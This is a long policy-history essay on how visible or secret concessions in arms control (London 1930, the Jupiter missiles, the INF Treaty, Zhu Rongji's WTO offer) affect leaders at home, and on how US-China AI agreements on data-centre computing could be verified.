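Senators vote on treaties in public, so their votes can't show what happens when a leader concedes in secret. They also can't show what happens in a country where the leadership controls the legislature. Four other episodes offer some evidence. In 1930, Japan's prime minister openly accepted limits on his navy. In 1962, President Kennedy made a secret concession. In 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev openly agreed to destroy far more missiles than the United States would. In 1999, the Chinese premier Zhu Rongji made a trade offer in private, and the American government published it.

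### Japan and the London Naval Treaty, 1930

At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, Japan accepted a limit of 60 percent of American strength in battleships. When the naval powers met in London in 1930 to limit smaller warships, Japan's navy wanted at least 70 percent. Its planners expected an American fleet to cross the Pacific in a war, and they counted on heavy cruisers and submarines to wear it down before the main battle.

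Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi wanted to save money and stay on good terms with Britain and the United States. His chief delegate, Wakatsuki Reijiro, privately thought 65 or 67 percent would be enough. Sadao Asada's *From Washington to London* uses Japanese naval archives to show how the naval staff tried to prevent any such compromise. Its chief, Admiral Kato Kanji, believed he had lost the argument in Washington for lack of public support, so this time he campaigned publicly for 70 percent, which meant the public would see any lower figure as a concession. He also asked an ally in London to send home "more and more telegrams about Anglo-American oppression".

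Voters do not seem to have shared his anger. Hamaguchi's party won 273 of 466 seats in an election during the conference, and TIME's *Seats for Shishi* reported a feeling that Japan's delegates could now yield a little without fearing "popular indignation". Hamaguchi had campaigned on the economy as well as on conciliation abroad, so the election was not a direct vote on cruisers.

On 13 March, the Japanese ambassador and an American senator worked out a compromise.

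| Ships | Japan demanded | Japan accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All smaller warships | 70 percent of American tonnage | 69.75 percent |
| Heavy cruisers | 70 percent | 60 percent on paper, about 72 percent until 1936 |
| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, the same as the United States |

The treaty allowed the United States 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers and Japan 108,400, or 60 percent of the American total. But the Americans promised not to complete three of their 10,000-ton ships while the treaty lasted. This would hold the American total to 150,000 tons, so in practice Japan would have 72 percent as much tonnage as the United States. Wakatsuki thought he had obtained the substance of what Japan wanted. Kato compared the terms to a pie crust with no filling. Naval officers thought the cut of about a third in submarines would ruin their war plans.

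Wakatsuki had tried to hide his telegrams from the navy by sending them in the ambassador's private codes. The navy's codebreakers read them anyway and were furious. Hamaguchi was still able to accept the compromise, partly because he was running the navy ministry himself while the minister was in London.

Kato then tried to appeal to the Emperor. The dispute had been about tonnage, but the navy now claimed that the government had usurped the Emperor's right of supreme command over the armed forces by overriding the navy's chief of staff. The main opposition party and right-wing groups took up the charge, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*.

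Most of the country still seems to have accepted the treaty. TIME reported that a crowd of 15,000 cheered Wakatsuki when he landed at Kobe, and that the Emperor sent him a 20-gallon cask of sake. Backed by senior statesmen and public opinion, Hamaguchi overcame the opposition in parliament, and Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930. The navy minister resigned immediately afterwards. *Ratification by Japan* (Otago Daily Times, 1930) reports that Kato's supporters had made the resignation a condition for dropping their opposition.

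Sagoya Tomeo, a young right-winger angry about the supreme command issue, shot Hamaguchi on 14 November. The prime minister resigned the following April and died of his wounds in August 1931, according to the National Diet Library's *Shooting of Prime Minister HAMAGUCHI Osachi*.

Hamaguchi therefore lost his life over a treaty that voters, parliament and the Emperor had all backed or at least tolerated. Keeping the new limits secret would not have appeased the naval staff, who would have had to plan around them anyway. Publicity probably mattered more for the shooting, since Sagoya was a civilian who would not otherwise have known about the quarrel. Even so, he was angry about the Emperor's authority rather than the cruiser ratio. Kawada (2004), in *Hamaguchi Osachi and the London Naval Treaty of 1930*, argues that Hamaguchi and Kato also disagreed about Japan's whole policy towards China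 and the United States. If so, a few more cruisers would not have satisfied Kato.

The Japanese navy also worked to undo the treaty. In July 1930, before Japan had ratified it, a council of senior officers declared that it opposed keeping the limits after 1936. A later navy minister forced out the officers who had supported the limits, and Japan walked out of the next naval conference. Asada concludes that the fight over the treaty strengthened its opponents, even though they had lost.

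### Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiters, 1962

The United States had stationed nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Turkey. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly demanded their removal in exchange for withdrawing Soviet missiles from Cuba. In public, Kennedy offered only a pledge not to invade Cuba.

That evening, President Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey in "four or five months", according to the Wilson Center. The National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, explains that the president wanted to keep this secret because the public and America's NATO allies would have seen an open agreement as a concession to blackmail.

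Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing. On 28 October, he sent Kennedy a private letter about it, saying he understood "the delicacy involved for you", according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. He told Dobrynin that such a document might surface one day and wreck his political career, according to a cable from Dobrynin that the National Security Archive has published.

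The president also called three former presidents and misled them about how the crisis had ended. The National Security Archive (2022) includes recordings of these calls in its collection on the cover-up.

The missiles were harder to hide, because trucks had to carry them out of Turkish bases. The State Department told its embassies to avoid any comparison with Cuba and to give photographers no official help. But it also advised the Turks and Italians not to stop anyone from taking pictures, since too much mystery would arouse suspicion, according to the National Security Archive. Even so, Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, reported that "almost everyone" in Italy's leadership believed in a Soviet-American agreement on the Jupiters, according to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

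The full story came out in stages. Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis* used newly declassified American records to conclude that Kennedy had made a "hedged promise" to withdraw the missiles later. According to the National Security Archive, the advisers who knew about it did not fully acknowledge an agreement until 1989, when Dobrynin described his meeting with Robert Kennedy. By then, both Kennedys had been dead for more than twenty years, so the disclosure could not cost either of them votes.

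So we know that Kennedy feared exposure, but we can't tell whether he was right to. Congressional elections were ten days away when his brother met Dobrynin. But he told his advisers that same day that a rational person would think the trade fair. He might also have kept the trade secret without any elections, because Turkey had not agreed to it and other allies might have wondered what else Washington would trade away. The fact that he wasn't punished doesn't show that secrecy protected him, since voters who had just seen the Soviet missiles leave Cuba might have forgiven him for giving up a few old ones in Turkey.

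Secrecy also shifted some of the political damage to Khrushchev. He appeared to have retreated in return for a vague pledge, and he could not tell the world what else he had won. His colleagues removed him in October 1964. Cuba was one of their complaints, along with his farm policies and his constant reorganisations of the Party.

### Gorbachev and the INF Treaty, 1987

Soviet negotiators had been willing to give up medium-range missiles, chiefly the SS-20, only as part of a package that also limited American missile defences. The Politburo discussed the deadlock on 26 February 1987. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested taking the SS-20 out of the package, though he admitted this would be "a step backwards", according to a record in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). Gorbachev announced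 the change within days.

In April, he made a concession that angered his officers more. He agreed to destroy the SS-23, a new mobile missile that the Soviet army called the Oka. Soviet officers saw no reason to include it, because they put its range at 400 kilometres and the treaty was to cover ranges from 500. Savranskaya and Blanton count it among the most advanced weapons the military had to sacrifice, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, later complained in a memoir about how Gorbachev had given it away.

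Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, an imbalance any newspaper reader could see. The 239 SS-23s were only 13 percent of the Soviet total, and few civilians would have known why they mattered. The officers' anger therefore depended much more on expert knowledge than on publicity.

Gorbachev could go ahead partly because he had already weakened the military's political position. A CIA assessment, *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), traces this to his first hours in power, when he excluded senior officers from his predecessor's funeral. Soon afterwards, he denied Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov the full Politburo seat that the previous two ministers had held.

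On 28 May 1987, a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square after flying through Soviet air defences. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss Sokolov and tighten his control. He had given up the SS-23 a month earlier, so the landing can't explain that concession, but it may help explain why the military did not stop him from signing the treaty that December.

The General Staff had also made it harder for itself to object, because its own experts had drafted the plan to abolish all nuclear weapons that Gorbachev announced in January 1986. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev's biographer Andrei Grachev compared the drafters to the Americans who had proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in 1981, since neither group expected the other side to agree. Once Washington did agree to destroy a whole class of missiles, Soviet officers could hardly reject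 the principle. The treaty also removed the American Pershing II missiles from West Germany. Soviet planners feared that these missiles could strike deep inside their country within about ten minutes.

At a parliamentary hearing on ratification, Akhromeyev and other officers endorsed the treaty. A general said it would save more than $80 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact to Free Troops, Save $80 Million, Soviet Military Says*. Their support is weak evidence of what they thought, since an officer who opposed Gorbachev in front of reporters would have risked his career.

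The officers resembled the elites in Weeks's theory who dislike a concession but cannot coordinate against the leader. That changed in August 1991, when the defence minister who had replaced Sokolov joined a coup against Gorbachev, and Akhromeyev offered the plotters his help. By then, the INF Treaty was at most one old grievance among many, because Gorbachev had lost Eastern Europe and was about to sign away much of the central government's power.

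### Zhu Rongji's trade offer, 1999

China had been trying to join the world trade system since 1986, and it needed American agreement to enter the World Trade Organization (WTO). President Bill Clinton wrote to President Jiang Zemin three times between November 1998 and February 1999 to urge a quick deal. Late that February, an enlarged Politburo meeting apparently approved broad concessions, according to *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith, 1999). After NATO began bombing Serbia in March, some officials wanted Premier Zhu Rongji to cancel his April trip to Washington, but he went.

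Zhu offered to cut tariffs and open markets such as farming, telecommunications, banking and insurance. Clinton's foreign policy advisers wanted to accept, but his domestic advisers warned that Congress would reject a deal without more protection for American unions and industries. Clinton sided with his domestic advisers.

An American official said the talks had produced "98% of a market-access package, which we are locking in", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trade Accord Eludes Clinton, China's Zhu*. The US Trade Representative's office then posted a 17-page list of China's concessions on its website. Fewsmith thinks the office hoped to win over American businesses and stop China from retreating. Zhu had already said at a press conference with Clinton that China could not join "without making concessions", according to Georgetown University's oral history of the negotiations. But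 he had not told the Chinese public what the concessions were.

The list gave Zhu's opponents details to attack. *Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA* (Lai, 2001) reports that six ministries and a state bureau whose industries faced foreign competition asked who had made these decisions and why nobody had consulted them. Critics in the legislature, which the conservative Li Peng led, accused Zhu of trying too hard to please the Americans. People online called him a traitor, and others compared his offer to the 21 demands Japan made in 1915 in an attempt to dominate China.

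China's trade minister called the American list "inaccurate". Months later, Chinese negotiators still disputed 15 of its points. Under the list, for example, foreigners could own 51 percent of some telecommunications companies, but the Chinese said they had offered 49.

After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 8 May, Beijing time, student demonstrators joined in calling Zhu a traitor. At a Politburo meeting soon afterwards, Li Peng reportedly criticised Zhu for acting as a separate centre of power, speaking carelessly in the United States and pushing too many reforms at once. The reported criticisms did not include a charge that Zhu had exceeded his instructions.

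Fewsmith reports that Jiang agreed with Li Peng's criticisms, but Lai reports that Jiang told the Politburo that Zhu had barely stayed within its limits and that its members shared responsibility. The two accounts may describe different meetings. Fewsmith relied partly on anonymous interviews and Lai partly on press reports, so neither is certain. Fewsmith suggests that Zhu became a scapegoat for Jiang, whom some nationalists in the military considered the real traitor. By June, Zhu had lost responsibility for reforming state companies, though he remained premier until 2003.

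Talks stopped for four months. Jiang then took personal charge, and the leadership told the media to avoid sensational coverage of the negotiations. On 15 November, the two governments signed an agreement that let foreign investors own 49 to 50 percent of telecommunications ventures. Fewsmith judged the agreement roughly as strong as the April offer. In a telephone poll of 1,156 Chinese people days later, 98.9 percent agreed that joining the WTO was in China's interest. The figure is implausibly high, and favourable news coverage probably raised it, but there was nothing like the uproar of the spring.

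The contrast between April and November is the best evidence in any of these episodes, because the country, the leaders and most of the terms were the same. The concessions were visible both times, but in November China received something in return and Jiang had endorsed the deal. Fewsmith thinks that if Clinton had accepted in April, Zhu would have been applauded at home, though some of the applause would have been insincere. The embassy bombing complicates the comparison because it made any concession to the United States look worse, but the ministries had begun attacking Zhu before the bombing.

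Visibility also caused problems for Clinton. He had turned down the offer because he wanted to avoid a fight with Congress, but businesses and influential senators then criticised him for it, according to Duesterberg's *Zhu Rongji, Political Magician*. Within a week, he had telephoned Zhu and promised to get China into the WTO by the end of the year.

### When the other side can publish

A leader who makes a private offer depends on the other government's silence. Khrushchev kept Kennedy's secret even though publishing it would have made him look stronger. He had good reason to wait, because Kennedy could have denied the promise and left the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. The American trade officials of 1999 had less reason to stay quiet. They already had a detailed offer from China and thought publishing it would make it harder to withdraw. Instead, publication gave Chinese officials a reason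 to disown parts of it.

Let s again be the points of support a leader loses for the concession itself, and let h be the additional points he loses if he hides it and someone reveals it. If p is the probability of exposure while he can still suffer for it, he loses an average of p × (s + h) points by hiding the concession. He does better to hide it only if p is less than s ÷ (s + h).

With s = 10 and h = 5, he should hide the concession if the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. If concealment would enrage people, so that h is 30, he should hide it only if the chance is below one-quarter. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why Kennedy's gamble was reasonable even though the secret came out in 1989, when exposure could no longer hurt him.

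Zhu's position was worse than this calculation suggests, because his concessions were exposed without a deal. Suppose an agreement gains a leader 12 points at home and the concession loses him 10. He comes out 2 points ahead if the agreement is signed, but 10 points behind if the other side refuses his offer and it is published. A Chinese leader who remembers 1999 might therefore avoid making a generous AI offer until he is confident that the American president will accept it. He could also insist that both sides present their concessions at the same time, so that neither could embarrass the other without embarrassing itself.

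Keeping an AI concession secret would often be harder than hiding the Jupiter promise. Kennedy needed to tell only a few trusted advisers, and he could pass off the removal of ageing missiles as modernisation. A cap on computing power would involve executives and engineers at several companies, any of whom could tell a journalist. A promise not to use AI for a particular military purpose would be easier to hide, but the other side would find it hard to check.

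### The four episodes compared

| Episode | Who could see the concession | Who punished the leader | Result | What else could explain the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1930 | Everyone | Naval staff, opposition party and an armed nationalist | Japan ratified the treaty, and Hamaguchi died of his wounds | The supreme command charge and a wider dispute over foreign policy |
| United States, 1962 | A few American advisers and the Soviet leadership | Nobody | The Jupiters left Turkey | Kennedy's success in Cuba might have protected him anyway |
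| Soviet Union, 1987 | Everyone | Officers objected but could not stop Gorbachev | Both countries destroyed their missiles | The Party's control of the military kept the cost low |
| China, April 1999 | Ministries and the public, once Washington published the list | Ministries, Li Peng and nationalists | Zhu lost authority, and China signed in November | China had no deal to show for the offer, Zhu already had enemies, and the embassy bombing followed |

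Voters did not remove a leader for a visible concession in any of these episodes, and the strongest opposition came from officers, officials and rivals. That fits the theories about elites better than those about the public. But historians remember these cases because they were dramatic, and the four leaders governed under such different political systems that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of visibility.

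Secret concessions also enter the record only after someone reveals them, so we can't infer from the Jupiter deal how often secrecy works. A fair sample would need to include promises that nobody discovered, along with the many agreements in which leaders made concessions that hardly anyone noticed.

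## Inspection and monitoring as a concession

Leaders can sometimes keep a concession secret, as Kennedy did when he promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, but foreign inspections of factories are hard to hide. Inspections also create opponents among people who accept the limit being checked. A company that never wanted to make a banned product may fear that inspectors will steal its trade secrets, and a general who is glad to scrap an old missile may not want foreigners near the new one beside it. Critics will accuse the inspectors of spying, and some inspectors may in fact be spies. Even hawks who demand inspections in China may refuse to allow them at home.

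### Chemical weapons, 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans states from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Because ordinary factories handle chemicals that could also go into weapons, the treaty lets international inspectors visit them. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any place it suspects, and the host country has no right to refuse.

The ban itself required little of the United States. Congress had told the army in 1985 to destroy most of its chemical stockpile, and President George H. W. Bush promised in 1991 to give up the rest once a treaty took effect. So Jesse Helms and other Senate opponents could hardly defend the weapons. They warned instead that hostile countries would cheat or stay out, and that inspectors would steal secrets from American companies. But the chemical manufacturers' association supported the treaty. It had helped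 officials write the rules on confidential information, and its members would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out.

The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds, and attached 28 conditions. One required the president to certify that no sample from an American site would go to a laboratory abroad. Another required a search warrant if a site's owner refused entry. The 1998 law that put the convention into effect went further by letting the president refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security.

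These exemptions let Clinton satisfy opponents without spending money, and few voters noticed them. But they weakened the treaty, because if every member kept its samples at home, inspectors would have to rely on laboratories in the country they suspected. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no president had to decide whether to refuse one. In an AI agreement, China could copy each American exemption, and the senators who had demanded the exemptions might then cite China's versions as proof that the agreement could not catch cheating.

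### Biological weapons, 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Members of the convention later spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories and admit visitors to them.

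On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told delegates in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, even with changes. His government thought the protocol's inspection visits would rarely catch cheating but could expose company secrets and American defences against germ weapons. American drug companies had lobbied for tight limits on the visits. The government also had its own secrets. That September, the New York Times revealed that the government had built a small germ plant from parts anyone could buy, to learn how easily a terrorist could do the same.

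The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the protocol would have required it to give up only its privacy. Refusing the protocol also seems to have done President George W. Bush very little political harm at home. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, concluded that Washington had passed up the chance of routine inspections in Russia mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

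AI companies resemble drug companies more than bulk chemical producers, because much of their value lies in information that a visitor could carry away. The most valuable information is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model.

### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors into its military sites. American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they were confident that Moscow would say no.

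The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to foreign inspections of its troop exercises in Europe in 1986. At a Politburo meeting that August, the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky argued for accepting them because Soviet officers would also learn about Western forces. Marshal Akhromeyev objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him and sent him to the negotiations in Stockholm to announce the new position. The agreement that 35 states adopted there in September required each of them to accept up to three inspections a year.

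In the INF talks on medium-range missiles, the United States had been demanding inspections "anytime, anywhere". When Gorbachev proposed very intrusive inspections in 1987, American officials began to ask how much Soviet inspectors might see of stealth aircraft and radar. Critics joked that the Soviets could demand to inspect the factory that made Froot Loops cereal. The United States backed away from its own proposal. The final treaty allowed short-notice visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring at the gate of one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

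Within the Soviet Union, inspection mainly hurt military officers, because it would embarrass them in front of their own leaders as well as the Americans. Gorbachev could impose inspection on them because he had already weakened the military politically.

### A rival account: monitoring exposes military secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this history without giving domestic politics a leading role. Rival states rarely agree to stop arming, even though both would save money and enough monitoring would solve the problem of cheating. They argue this is because monitoring reveals more than whether a state is complying. For example, an inspector looking for banned missiles on a base also learns where its defences are weak.

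A workable agreement must therefore give the monitoring state a good enough chance of catching a cheat, without revealing so much that it would rather use the information to attack or outbuild its rival. The following example uses invented numbers, simplifies the model, and ignores the fact that states discount the future.

Suppose China has a 20 percent chance of secretly gaining a decisive AI system before anyone can react. Success would leave it 15 points better off than complying. If it fails, inspectors detect the attempt with probability t, and China loses 5 points because the agreement ends. The attempt itself costs 1 point. On average, cheating changes China's position by

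(0.2 × 15) − (0.8 × t × 5) − 1 = 2 − 4t

so China will comply only if t is at least 0.5.

Suppose the agreement is worth 6 points to the United States, while exploiting what its inspectors learn is worth 3 + 4t, where t is the level of inspection. The United States keeps the agreement only if t is no higher than 0.75, so any level between 0.5 and 0.75 works. But if inspectors pick up secrets twice as fast, exploiting them is worth 3 + 8t, and the United States would break the agreement at any t above 0.375. Monitoring China closely enough still requires a t of at least 0.5, so no agreement is possible.

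Coe and Vaynman test the theory on documents from three periods. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how little equipment it had and make France doubt British promises of help. In Iraq, the same security office hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who examined it would have learned how to reach him. He obstructed them even though he had no banned weapons left. Coe and Vaynman argue that agreement became possible in the INF talks after both governments concluded that narrower inspections would reveal little of military importance.

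They think that earlier scholars overrated domestic politics, and that hawks cause trouble only because each state refuses the monitoring that would satisfy the other state's hawks. If monitoring didn't endanger secrets, the hawks' main objection would disappear.

The INF Treaty partly supports the view that security concerns limit inspection more than domestic politics does, because the Senate approved it overwhelmingly even though Soviet inspectors would live in Utah. The failure of the biological weapons protocol partly fits too, since Washington wanted to protect biodefence secrets. But drug companies opposed visits to protect their profits, and revealing a vaccine recipe would hardly change the balance of power. Domestic politics could also help explain the Soviet evidence. Soviet leaders judged the risk of inspection to be small partly because they had stopped deferring to officers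 who had their own failings to hide. Saddam feared for himself as much as for Iraq. An authoritarian leader may see little difference between a military secret and one that could help his rivals remove him.

AI would make the two accounts harder to tell apart, because a company's most valuable secret could also be a military one. Inspection would be easier in that data centres, like battleships, are large and hard to hide, but harder in that the same building can do civilian or military work without looking any different.

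Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives domestic politics more weight. It argues that political upheaval in one state can make its rival more willing to accept intrusive monitoring. A government that is almost certain its rival will cheat sees no point in a deal. If new leaders or a weakened president in the rival state make that government less certain, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with close inspection. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the midterm elections. By this reasoning, the Democratic victory in November 2026 might make Beijing more willing to try an agreement, unless Beijing was already sure that both American parties wanted the same thing.

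### What AI verification would require

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes methods that governments can use without anyone's permission, such as satellite photography, from those that need the host's approval or new rules for hardware. No leader has to defend letting satellites pass overhead. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

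Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expected only limited verification even then. The Shenzhen promise to keep humans involved in major military actions was easy to make partly because no one would have to let inspectors check it.

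Proposals for checking data centres generally begin with chip accounting, a register of who holds advanced chips and where. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the most advanced AI development, explains in its *Summary* (2026) that governments would also need to know how the chips are used and what the resulting AI can do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, focuses on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Under its proposal, each state would have to declare these activities, and inspectors would check that the declarations were true and omitted no large activity, whether at a known data centre or a hidden one.

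For known data centres, one method combines power meters with a small computer that both sides trust. Suppose inspectors estimate from the meters that a data centre did about 100 units of computing in a month, and its operator declares jobs totalling 98. The trusted computer reruns randomly chosen parts of those jobs. If the genuine jobs total only 70 units, the operator has about 30 to explain. Inspectors could also use network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, or security features built into the chips.

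Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying, for a total of six methods. If three methods each caught a violation half the time and failed independently, the violation would escape all three only one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The methods may not be independent in China, where a security service that could silence a whistleblower could also coach the staff whom inspectors interviewed. A cheat would also exploit gaps between the checks, for example by building a hidden data centre if inspectors would probably notice a false declaration but miss the building.

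The objectors listed in the table are inferred from each group's interests, because neither government has publicly put such a scheme to its own officials or companies.

| Measure | Likely objectors in the United States | Likely objectors in China | How visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Cloud companies, and agencies with secret computing sites | The armed forces, and companies holding chips that entered China illegally | Low, unless the register leaks |
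| Data-centre inspection | AI companies, intelligence agencies and hawkish legislators | The armed forces and state security | Very high |
| Taps and meters | Data-centre operators worried about theft and delays | Internet regulators and operators | Low until someone calls the devices spyware |
| Monitoring features inside chips | Chipmakers worried about foreign sales | Internet regulators, and anyone who distrusts American suppliers | Low until someone calls them a back door |
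| Whistleblowers and interviews | Companies with confidentiality agreements | Party and security officials | Low, but a single defector could make it front-page news |

Chip accounting could create a political problem for an American president, even though it looks like the easiest place to start. An accurate Chinese register would list chips that companies had obtained in violation of American export controls. Beijing might want an amnesty for those chips, and a president who granted one would have to explain why the companies could keep smuggled goods.

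### The dispute over the H20

China has already objected to monitoring features inside chips. On 31 July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to let sales of Nvidia's H20 chip resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location checks on exported chips, which a bill introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May would require. It also claimed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature, but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors (hidden access that bypasses security). The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary questioning whether Nvidia could be trusted.

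The dispute supports the prediction that low-visibility hardware becomes a public issue once someone calls it spying, since Beijing did not need proof that the H20 had a tracker. The dispute also supports part of Coe and Vaynman's account, because a chip that reports its location could help an enemy find and attack a data centre. But Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a commercial reason to frighten them away from Nvidia whatever it believed about the H20.

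The objection in China came from officials, and there is no sign that public anger pushed them into it. No one had offered China a deal, either. American lawmakers wanted to track chips in China without letting China track chips in the United States. Beijing might react differently to a device that Chinese engineers had helped design and that was also installed in American data centres. After the summons, though, any Chinese official who accepted monitoring inside an American chip would have to explain why it was no longer a threat.

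The American chipmaker Nvidia objected too. In August, its security chief wrote that building back doors or remote shutdown switches into its chips would be a gift to hackers. Baker and colleagues also list distrust of suppliers as a problem with features built into chips. They think some external devices could work with existing chips. Such devices might suit both governments better because neither would have to trust the chipmaker.

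### The fear that only America would comply

American hawks object more to AI arms control itself than to particular monitoring devices. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They expect American courts and regulators to make companies obey an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that China did not comply. They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a cyberattack. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this claim.

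The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence that the fear of cheating is justified. But the treaty it violated had no inspections, so the case also supports including them. Coe and Vaynman would add that good monitoring removes the need for trust, because a state that expects to be caught gains nothing by cheating.

The main dispute is still whether good monitoring is possible. Inspectors may be able to count the chips that trained a model even if they cannot know what it will write next. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to restrict China's access to chips and the machines that make them, which is practical only because few companies can supply them. Having so few suppliers would also help inspectors count chips, although it would help less as China made more of its own. Dodge and Hochberg reply that smugglers already evade American controls, and cite three men whom Singapore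 charged in 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. But Beijing has no reason to help enforce those controls, while it would have some reason to help enforce an agreement that also limited the United States.

A harder problem is how Washington would respond if it caught China cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank that published Dodge and Hochberg's article, contends that American governments tend to avoid confronting violations and keep to agreements long after opponents have stopped. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019. AI can change a great deal in five years. A president who had presented an agreement as a triumph would also have a political reason to doubt the first reports that China was breaking it.

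The United States might not fully comply either. Congress created the 1998 exemptions, and an AI company that thought its rivals in China were cheating would lobby for exemptions too.

### Designs that reveal less

Inspectors can sometimes check a weapon without seeing it directly. At Votkinsk, the Soviet Union was allowed to keep making the SS-25 missile, which had the same first stage as the banned SS-20. American engineers built an X-ray scanner that measured only the second stage, where the two missiles differed, so inspectors could tell them apart without opening the container. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images covered a few centimetres more than the treaty allowed, but the monitoring continued.

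Harack and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which data centres would contain simple devices that record evidence of what the chips had done. A separate data centre, whose hardware and code both governments had inspected, would analyse the evidence and report only whether the rules had been followed. Neither government would see the other's models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, considers this confidentiality essential because a check acceptable for road traffic data would be unacceptable for state secrets.

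If the system worked, it would remove most of the obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe. It would also require fewer foreigners in server halls, which would give political opponents fewer photographs to use. But outsiders would find the evidence harder to judge. In 1987, a senator could picture an American standing at the gate in Votkinsk. To accept a "compliant" result from a sealed computer, a senator would have to trust engineers he has never met, some of them Chinese. A president would probably need a hawk with a strong technical reputation to vouch for the system, much as Obama needed Republicans to vouch for New START.

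Another option is to assign inspections to an international agency that reports only violations. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026) examines what AI inspectors could borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Leaders could also defend an agency's inspections more easily at home, since Xi could say that he had admitted the United Nations rather than the Americans. Coe and Vaynman warn that such an agency must be hard to infiltrate. Chinese officials could justify refusing inspections by citing reports that the CIA placed agents in the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

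Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programmes to test the technology, and these could also gauge domestic opposition. If each country allowed inspections of one commercial data centre that did no military work, both governments would learn who objected, and how strongly, before they had to defend inspections of anything more sensitive.

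## How Washington reacted to AI talks and chip sales

Trump made two kinds of AI concession to China in 2025 and 2026. He agreed to talks on AI risks, and he let American companies sell China chips that he or Biden had blocked. Both involved the same president and the same rival, so comparing the reactions in Washington gives some idea of what makes a concession politically risky. Few members of Congress criticised the talks, and a group of senators wanted Trump to go further. Both parties attacked the chip sales, and by early December 2026 Congress was close to restricting them by law.

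### Reactions to the talks

On 23 September 2026, the day before the Washington summit was due to begin, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Trump with 16 colleagues. They urged him to seek a formal agreement with Xi on how companies develop, test and use frontier AI (the most capable models). They wanted the talks to cover human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification" of whatever the two sides agreed. The committee published the letter in *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

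The dialogue and incident channel that the governments announced that week fell far short of this. Some legislators would apparently defend a president who negotiated limits. But the senators did not say whether they would let China monitor American data centres in return, which is where verification would become controversial. There were also too few of them to approve a treaty, which needs 67 votes when every senator votes, about four times their number.

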